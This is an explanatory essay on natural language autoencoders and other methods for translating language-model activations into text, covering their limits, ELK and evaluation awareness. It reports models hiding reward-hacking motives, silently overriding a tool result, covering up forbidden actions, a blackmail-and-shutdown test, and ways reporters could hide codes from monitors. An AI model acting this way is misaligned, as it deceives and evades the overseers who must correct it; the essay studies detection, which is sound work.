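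The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation, scaled up by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned linear map converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

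With *h* for an activation, *z* for a description, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

*L* = E<sub>*h*</sub> E<sub>*z* ~ AV(·|*h*)</sub> [‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²].

The averages are over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each one. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even in English. Any string of tokens would work if the reconstructor could decode it.

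When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never met a middle-layer activation in the place of a word. They therefore gave both parts a supervised start:

1. They cut passages of text at random points and saved the activation at the last token.
2. They gave each shortened passage to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next, in no more than 200 words.
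3. They trained the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

Opus 4.5 was given the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a language model would be tracking. They set the style of everything that follows, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. If the model under study tracks something that Opus 4.5 would never mention, the verbalizer starts with no examples of how to describe it.

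Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions by trial and error. In the versions for publicly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one gets the reward

*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with an error of 0.5 less likely. In the same step, ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to recover the original activations more closely from the new descriptions. In practice, the researchers use the logarithm of the error in the reward, although informal experiments suggest that the descriptions are better written without the logarithm.

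They also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such a penalty normally compares the model in training with a copy from before reinforcement learning, so a verbalizer that began to favour strange strings of tokens would lose reward even if the reconstructor could decode them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the supervised start and this penalty together were enough to keep the text readable, though its quality still declined as training went on.

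The penalty may make the concept gap harder to close. Hewitt and colleagues want people to learn new words for machine concepts, but a verbalizer that has to keep writing like its starting version has little freedom to coin any. It can still combine familiar words. For the unnamed mixture in the aircraft example, "busy traffic" would allow only a rough reconstruction, while "small speed changes and uneven climbs among a dozen closely spaced aircraft" would allow a better one and earn more reward. The method therefore somewhat encourages descriptions that go beyond the nearest available word, unlike a fixed list of concepts. An aircraft network would need a different design, though, because a copy of it could not write text.

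### How much of an activation fits into a paragraph

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E<sub>*h*</sub>[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²],

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄*, and the round trip leaves an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

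The initial supervised training typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the evaluated versions. During reinforcement learning, each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the score. Raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, a publicly available model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

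Variance depends on how much the numbers change from one activation to another, whether or not the change matters, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that the paragraph contains 70% of what the network is tracking. Suppose genre and topic account for 0.40 of the total variance of 0.50, and the model's plan for its next line accounts for 0.01. A description that conveys genre and topic perfectly but omits the plan scores 0.80. Adding the plan raises the score only to 0.82, even though the plan may be the one thing an operator needs to know.

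Features that seem relevant to a task may explain only part of the variance in a model's activations, and the model may not need them. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the language model GPT-2 small on sentences where it had to work out which of two named people was receiving something. The full set of features explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but 15 features that responded to particular names explained only 31%. An operator who read only these obviously relevant features would have missed most of the variation. The features were also not essential to the task, since the model still gave the right name in 98% of test sentences after Munigety removed all 15.

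The score also measures what the text conveys to the reconstructor, which began as a copy of the same network. From "a children's verse about a rabbit", the reconstructor can fill in hundreds of numerical details typical of such verses, none of which a person would get from the phrase. As with the clock networks, a description can be short because the recipient already has most of the knowledge needed to read it.

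The missing 20% to 40% is just as hard to interpret. Some of it may be information that no paragraph could hold, but some may come from an undertrained reconstructor or from variation that the network never uses. The score is also an average over ordinary text, so it could be much lower in the unusual situations where operators most need help.

Comparisons between models confirm that a higher FVE does not always mean more informative text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models, then tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests. Within a single training run, FVE and test results rose together, though the results sometimes improved only slightly. On one test, for example, the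 Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%.

Read cautiously, the results suggest that a copy of the network can recover most of the variation in a typical activation from a few hundred words. This is still notable, because an activation contains thousands of numbers and the text is limited to under 500 tokens. The verbalizer can't succeed by copying the whole input, since many training passages were longer than this limit.

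### A planned rhyme

The researchers looked at what these descriptions reveal in particular cases, most of them involving Opus 4.6. In one, they gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". An earlier Anthropic study had found that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, considers possible rhymes before it starts the second line. Opus 4.6 seems to do the same, because the descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

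To check this, they edited the description and converted the edit back into numbers:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout.
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ.
3. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, using *h* + α‖*h*‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength of the change.
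4. They let the model write the second line.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were awkward, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan, so the Opus 4.6 autoencoder may have been reading a less suitable layer.

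The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection, and another of their experiments avoids it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and applied the difference in the same way. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. Neither word names a kind of number, so the edit must have affected something earlier in the model's choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

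### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, though the word probably wasn't the trigger. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and they seemed to focus on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

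They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each conversation, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

This pattern suggested that someone may have translated foreign-language prompts into English for training but left the replies in the original language, which would have trained the model to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching stops.

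In this case, more clearly than in the other two, a reader led to a useful action. It's hard to see how an oracle would have done the same, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker before the message gave any sign of it. The explanation helped developers who had time to search the training data. A user who had just received a reply in Russian would have found an instruction to ask again in English more helpful.

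### A tool result that the model ignored

In the third case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later took its answer from that calculation. The researchers checked this with a different method, an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature from a sparse autoencoder contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model processed the problem. The final answer drew on both the earlier calculation and the tool's result, but more strongly on the calculation, which is consistent with the descriptions.

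The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. An operator who saw only that token's description could easily have concluded that the model had planned to deceive. A short message about a single activation can mislead even when it accurately reports what the activation contains, because it doesn't show whether the same content was present earlier.

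In a real deployment, an operator who received a message such as "answer comes from the model's own calculation, not the tool" could run the tool again. Researchers, not the autoencoder, arrived at that message by comparing descriptions from many tokens. They recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens because individual details are often confabulations, or fluent but false claims.

### An audit for a hidden motive

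Case studies can favour the examples that worked best, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. Anthropic had previously trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the automated scorers that companies use to train language models. For example, the scorers supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

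The auditor was an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented flaws in the scorers; finding the chocolate alone did not count. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until its grades matched theirs.

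According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time when they could not see the model's training data. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's activations. In a typical success, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and ran the autoencoder on that reply. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions then labelled adding chocolate as a known bias of the scorers. The text used to train the autoencoder contained none of the invented documents, but both parts of the autoencoder began as copies of the altered model and could have inherited the information from it.

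The improvement is large in relative terms, but the auditor still failed about six times out of seven. The result also depended on reading the right layer. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them. When auditors could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder brought no benefit. The autoencoder helped auditors connect a habit they had already seen with the reason behind it, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. Making that connection is closer to what an operator wants from an explanation.

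### From paragraphs to messages

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences, but its full output is far from a short message. Each description covers the activation for one token at one layer. Even at only 150 words per description, describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 150,000 words, which an operator would need more than ten hours to read. The descriptions are also slow to produce, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

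Someone therefore has to choose which tokens to read and which claims to pass on. Because the descriptions are ordinary text, another language model can search, group and summarise them. But the summariser needs information about what the operator would care about, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the overloaded sector.

One way to narrow the choice is to describe only what has changed. Companies often adapt an existing model with further training, and harmful habits can enter at that stage. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the same input *x* to an original model and its adapted version, subtracted one activation from the other,

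Δ(*x*) = *h*<sub>adapted</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>original</sub>(*x*),

and asked the verbalizer to describe the result. They used autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four public models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

A verbalizer trains on whole activations, so it might produce nonsense when given a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this on word analogies. For instance, they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". When they used activations from the words themselves, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer (here "queen"), and hardly any named the subtracted word.

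They also tested whether an autoencoder still works on an adapted model. After light retraining, reconstruction was about as good as before for the three smaller models but noticeably worse for the largest. Reconstruction failed completely on a version given extensive further training on computer code.

The main test used 20 versions of each model, each trained to conceal one secret word. The prompts never mentioned the word, but for most versions at least some descriptions of the difference did. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so an auditor could find the secret without having the adapted model write anything. For one model, extra training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret from 9.2% to 35.8% on versions left out of that training. For another, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

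The autoencoders did less well on broader changes. Three versions of one model had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and an AI system had to work out what had changed from each method's output. Its conclusions received grades from 1 to 5:

| What the AI system had to work with | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines the logit lens with other early methods | 3.55 |
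| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| No activations, but up to five questions to the original and adapted models | 1.80 |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues traced the weakness to the way the descriptions are written. Most opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Only some mentioned the subject of the harmful training, usually in passing, where a hurried reader would miss it. The labels recurred in almost every description, so the AI system treated them as the main finding. This way of opening comes from training, so a different set of starting summaries might make it less common.

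Older kinds of reader can also compare models. In October 2024, Anthropic published a preliminary method that fits one shared set of features to two models to separate the features both models have from those only one has. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in an adapted model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

### A change of priorities

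In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was focusing more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). For years its main aim had been to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

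Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers have relied on written reasoning to see what models are doing, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents need to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

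Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative. Natural language autoencoders are poorly suited to constant monitoring because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that probes and sparse autoencoders might use little enough compute for that job. Anthropic's researchers also try to confirm what the autoencoders' descriptions suggest by other methods before fully trusting it. An alert based on a few sampled descriptions would give an operator a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alert would be weak evidence that the model was behaving well.

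## Telling a true translation from a plausible one

A natural language autoencoder writes a fluent description of any activation it receives, whether or not the description is true. A description is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is sufficient for reconstruction if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, and useful if reading it helps someone act better.

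Gibberish can be sufficient for reconstruction if the reconstructor has learned to decode it, but it is useless to a person. A description can also be useful without being faithful. "The model thinks this user is Russian" would have led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training data even if the network had been tracking only an odd turn of phrase. Training rewards descriptions only for being sufficient for reconstruction and for being written in a familiar style.

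### The diamond in the vault

Alignment researchers were studying the difference between true and convincing reports before these autoencoders existed. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the system carries out a given plan. A thief could make the footage look normal by putting a screen in front of a camera and playing a film of the diamond on it, but the predictor's internal state might still represent the theft.

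The designers try to get at that knowledge by training a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it to match the answers people give after watching the footage. Two different kinds of reporter could match those answers perfectly. A direct translator answers from what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator works out what the footage shows and gives the answer a person watching it would believe.

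| What happens | What the footage shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two cases cannot distinguish the reporters, because both reporters give the right answer. Adding the third case to the training data would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly, because the person's answer in that case is wrong.

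ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains why training might produce the human simulator. It models the predictor's knowledge and a person's knowledge as two networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human simulator translates only the observations between the networks, then infers everything else as a person would. A direct translator also has to translate the hidden variables, which is harder when the concept gap is wide. If training favours simple or fast reporters, it could therefore produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

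The problem is less serious when later events reveal the truth. A reporter for air traffic could learn from what pilots requested instead of what controllers believed they would request. The problem is most serious when people's answers are wrong and no later event corrects them.

### Replies and counterexamples

ARC considers it sensible to install more cameras, including some that watch the others, but not enough, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat any set of sensors. It also thinks it would be dangerous and unstable to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

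In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC tested proposals by looking for counterexamples, conceivable cases where the training would still favour a dishonest reporter.

A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so one group of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward without giving truer answers, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage.

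Other proposals relied on continuity. Suppose a thief raises the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the film. The direct translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Designers could penalise such jumps when the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, a small change such as adding "not" reverses the meaning, and an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

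A third group of proposals resembles a natural language autoencoder. A second AI system would guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter would earn a reward when the guesses were good. ARC objected that the two could develop a hidden code. The reporter could pass on information through its phrasing, or through made-up answers to questions that people cannot check. Requiring short, consistent answers would make this harder. But some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have so little connection to anything else that the reporter could still hide a code in made-up answers about them.

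These counterexamples show only that the proposals could fail. ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, a much higher standard than most engineering has to meet. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), a later paper with a similar name, uses experiments to look for patterns in activations that indicate the truth even when a model's output is false.

The essay *core assumptions of elk* points out that the problem assumes the predictor has a concept of the diamond, or something close to one. Without that overlap, which a natural latent would guarantee under the conditions described earlier, there would be no natural difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. Even a perfect solution would therefore help only with questions people can already ask. A controller could learn whether a pilot will ask to climb, but has no words to ask about the unnamed mixture itself.

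### False details and true themes

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words, and researchers can check some of these descriptions against the text the model was given. For example, they can check whether the preceding text mentions a certain king, as a description claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Haiku 4.5 made some mistakes but was generally reliable.

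Many of the claims were confabulations, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names, and both were more reliable than supposed quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records correctly gave the subject but named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

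The researchers also described the activations at each of the last ten tokens of a text, and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had appeared in earlier ones. Repetition is a practical guide to what to put in a short message, but it would not catch a systematic error. The same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions, so if it tended to misdescribe some kind of activation, the mistake would show up in most of them.

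They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim usually worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. A claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty, for example, evidently still helps the reconstructor find the right region. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

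One way to check for hidden codes is to rewrite the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. In one set of tests, paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly reduced the fraction of variance explained, and this reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent, or cutting them to two or three sentences, reduced the fraction more, but these changes also removed information.

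All the claims checked for truth were about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to claims about what the model is thinking. Operators need those claims most and cannot look them up.

### The same score with the meanings swapped

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses relabelling to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean.

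Suppose a verbalizer truthfully writes "expects a reward" for activation *h*<sub>1</sub> and "expects a penalty" for activation *h*<sub>2</sub>, and a reconstructor turns each phrase back into something close to the original activation. Now suppose a new verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes, and a new reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activations.

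1. The new verbalizer describes *h*<sub>1</sub> as "expects a penalty".
2. The new reconstructor changes this to "expects a reward".
3. It then produces the same approximation of *h*<sub>1</sub> as before.

Every activation makes the round trip exactly as well as it did before, but anyone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English will believe the opposite of the truth. In symbols, let σ be any reversible rewriting of texts, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The new pair computes

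(AR ∘ σ<sup>−1</sup>) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

so any score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. How well a person can use the descriptions depends on whether the person and the verbalizer give the words the same meanings.

The theorem shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee readability, but Denamganaï accepts that the two could still be correlated in the autoencoders that training actually produces. There is some reason to expect this, since training penalizes departures from the verbalizer's initial style, and swapping "reward" and "penalty" throughout would be such a departure. But this style penalty does not depend on whether a description is true, so it gives little protection against a familiar phrase used in the wrong place.

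The paraphrasing test would not detect a swap of meanings either. If the reconstructor had learned to treat any mention of punishment as a sign of reward, changing "penalty" to "punishment" or translating the message into French would not affect the reconstruction.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows that two autoencoders can reconstruct about equally well but differ greatly in how plausible their claims are. Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder from a normal start and another from deliberately implausible descriptions. The two autoencoders explained nearly the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first one's figure from 21%. The rate of false claims in Anthropic's autoencoders stayed flat, but the studies used different models and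 definitions of a bad claim.

### Recognising the conversation without the facts

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. The experiment used about 95 real conversations for each of two public models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and the autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers had released for them.

For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of four aspects, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, a story about "reality-shifting" might become one about "time-traveling". A second language model had to choose the true account, given either the autoencoder's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation or the conversation itself.

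The judge could sometimes guess the answer from the accounts alone, because the rivals were all edits of the same original. Denamganaï therefore ran the test again with a description from a different conversation and used that score as a floor. The result is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

With Qwen's descriptions, for example, the true account beat 61.5% of its rivals, counting ties as half. The floor was 56.3%, so the gain was about 12% of the possible improvement over the floor.

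| What the judge read | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 99.7% | About 100% |
| The autoencoder's description | 12% | 26% |
| An activation oracle's answer | Not tested | 19% |
| The logit lens's list of tokens | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The oracle's result is not a fair measure of what oracles can do, because its only instruction, "Describe this text", was not among its training questions, and it read a layer outside those used in training.

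The judge did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, which made the task easier. With Qwen's description as evidence, the true account beat 86% of them. The descriptions therefore contained enough to identify the conversation but little that could settle a claim about it. This fits Anurin's finding, also cited by Denamganaï, that the released autoencoders mostly summarise their input. An operator can easily use a summary to tell a chat about trademarks from one about cooking, but it may not show whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

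A hidden code between each autoencoder's verbalizer and reconstructor does not explain the result. Denamganaï had reconstructors convert both the descriptions and the accounts into activations and compared them. Gemma's reconstructor could use Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own could. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points over Qwen's when the true accounts kept their original wording, which suggests that Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor shared some private conventions. Both autoencoders still did badly at separating true accounts from false ones.

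The activation may never have contained the details. A linear probe on Qwen's activations, trained to recover a general summary of the conversation, gained only 17%, and there is no obvious reason for one activation near the end of a long conversation to store every fact from that conversation. This part of the experiment shows that an operator should not rely on the descriptions for details, but it does not show whether the problem lies in the verbalizer or the activation.

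### A hint that the descriptions left out

A second test used a fact that was present in the activation. Denamganaï asked the two models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and sometimes added a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)". In one example, Qwen answered B without the hint and D with it, so the hint had caused the answer. In the matching control, the same hint pointed to B, and Qwen answered B, as it would have without the hint.

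In both cases, the conversation contains a hint followed by the hinted answer. Finding out whether the hint made a difference requires the run without the hint, which the judge did not see. An operator might want to look inside a model to answer questions like this, because reading the conversation cannot settle them.

A linear probe could partly tell answers caused by a hint from answers that were the model's own. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 73% of the time for Qwen. For Gemma, the figure was 87% on one set of questions and 76% on the other. Guessing would give 50%. Yet none of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that the model was about to answer. Methods that relied on the descriptions gained no more than 8%.

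Hints that changed an answer usually pointed to a wrong option, so a judge who knew the right answers could often guess which hints had mattered. Denamganaï also removed this possible shortcut by using comparisons where every hint pointed to a wrong option, and the gains stayed just as small.

The comparison favours the probe because its training examples were labelled with the answer to this question, whereas the autoencoder was not trained to answer any particular question. Denamganaï also read the activation only at the position where the probe worked best for Qwen, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. Still, a designer who already knows which fact operators need would do better to train a probe for it and write the message in advance. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but if its description omits a cause, that is poor evidence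 that the cause was absent.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a philosophical account of why a good reconstruction can come with a bad explanation. Its example is a description that places the activation among apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation by where it occurs, while the second is a claim about what it does, which is what an operator wants to know.

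The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second part, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the result closer to the original activation, whether or not it is true.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an internal feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not contributed to the answer, replacing it would probably have left the answer unchanged, so this test could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

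One objection is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene, when they edited "reward" to "penalty" and the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this ties the activation to the model's choice, but not that it shows the activation is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, could respond in the same way. Their caution about the word "belief" is fair, but an operator may not need to settle the question, because the message "The mention of a reward is affecting the answer" would be useful on any of these readings.

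Their other criticism is harder to answer. Anthropic's researchers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. That works for a planned rhyme or a reply in the wrong language, but it is much harder for a hidden goal or deliberate deception, because with a deployed model there is no known answer to check against.

Šekrst and Geld propose that a tool should print claims about the text and claims about purpose in separate fields, and mark every claim about purpose as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They also propose that the tool report how often its checkable claims are false, and treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. Separate fields would suit a short message well. Assuming a minimum error rate is a sensible precaution, but no evidence yet shows that claims about purpose are wrong at least as often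 as claims about the text.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so developers want to detect this recognition even when the model does not mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to have it shut down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and in one run its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

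No one can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the descriptions changed too. In each conversation, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and counted the model as aware of testing if a grading model found a reference to it in any of the 50 descriptions.

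- **Tests and real use.** The grader flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 real coding sessions, the grader flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
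- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. A formal chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results went in the predicted direction. Šekrst and Geld object that the results would have gone the same way if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompt looked, or that it was laid out like a benchmark. Some of the researchers' own examples support this objection. For instance, they counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware, but although it names a well-known coding benchmark, it could just describe the layout.

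The steering evidence is inconclusive because the researchers added the difference at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. The verbalizer might therefore have been describing that difference, whether or not it changed what the model believed.

A stronger experiment would separate the model's belief that it is being tested from the prompt's resemblance to a test. Researchers could compare real homework questions formatted like a benchmark with tests disguised as ordinary work, where the model has other reasons to suspect a test. If the measure depended on the format, the descriptions would be reflecting the prompt's appearance rather than the model's belief.

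An operator would act differently depending on whether the model believes it is being tested or the prompt merely looks like a test. In the first case, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In the second, the operator has learned little about the model. A cautious message would be "activations related to testing; cause unknown".

The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer conversations than the model's own written remarks did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to a remark about testing often didn't mention testing. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

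### Asking the model itself

An operator could skip the autoencoder and ask the model whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the question might prompt the model to reread the conversation and reach a new conclusion, and that a deceptive model could lie.

A more basic doubt is whether models can observe their own internal states at all. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could get from the input alone. The model must also represent something about its own internal state, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely be in that state. They re-examined several experiments that seemed to show introspection.

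In one experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones, which it did better than chance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that simple classifiers trained only on the words in the sentences did at least as well as the model. When they chose a grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. The model could therefore have been sorting the sentences by content without observing its own activations.

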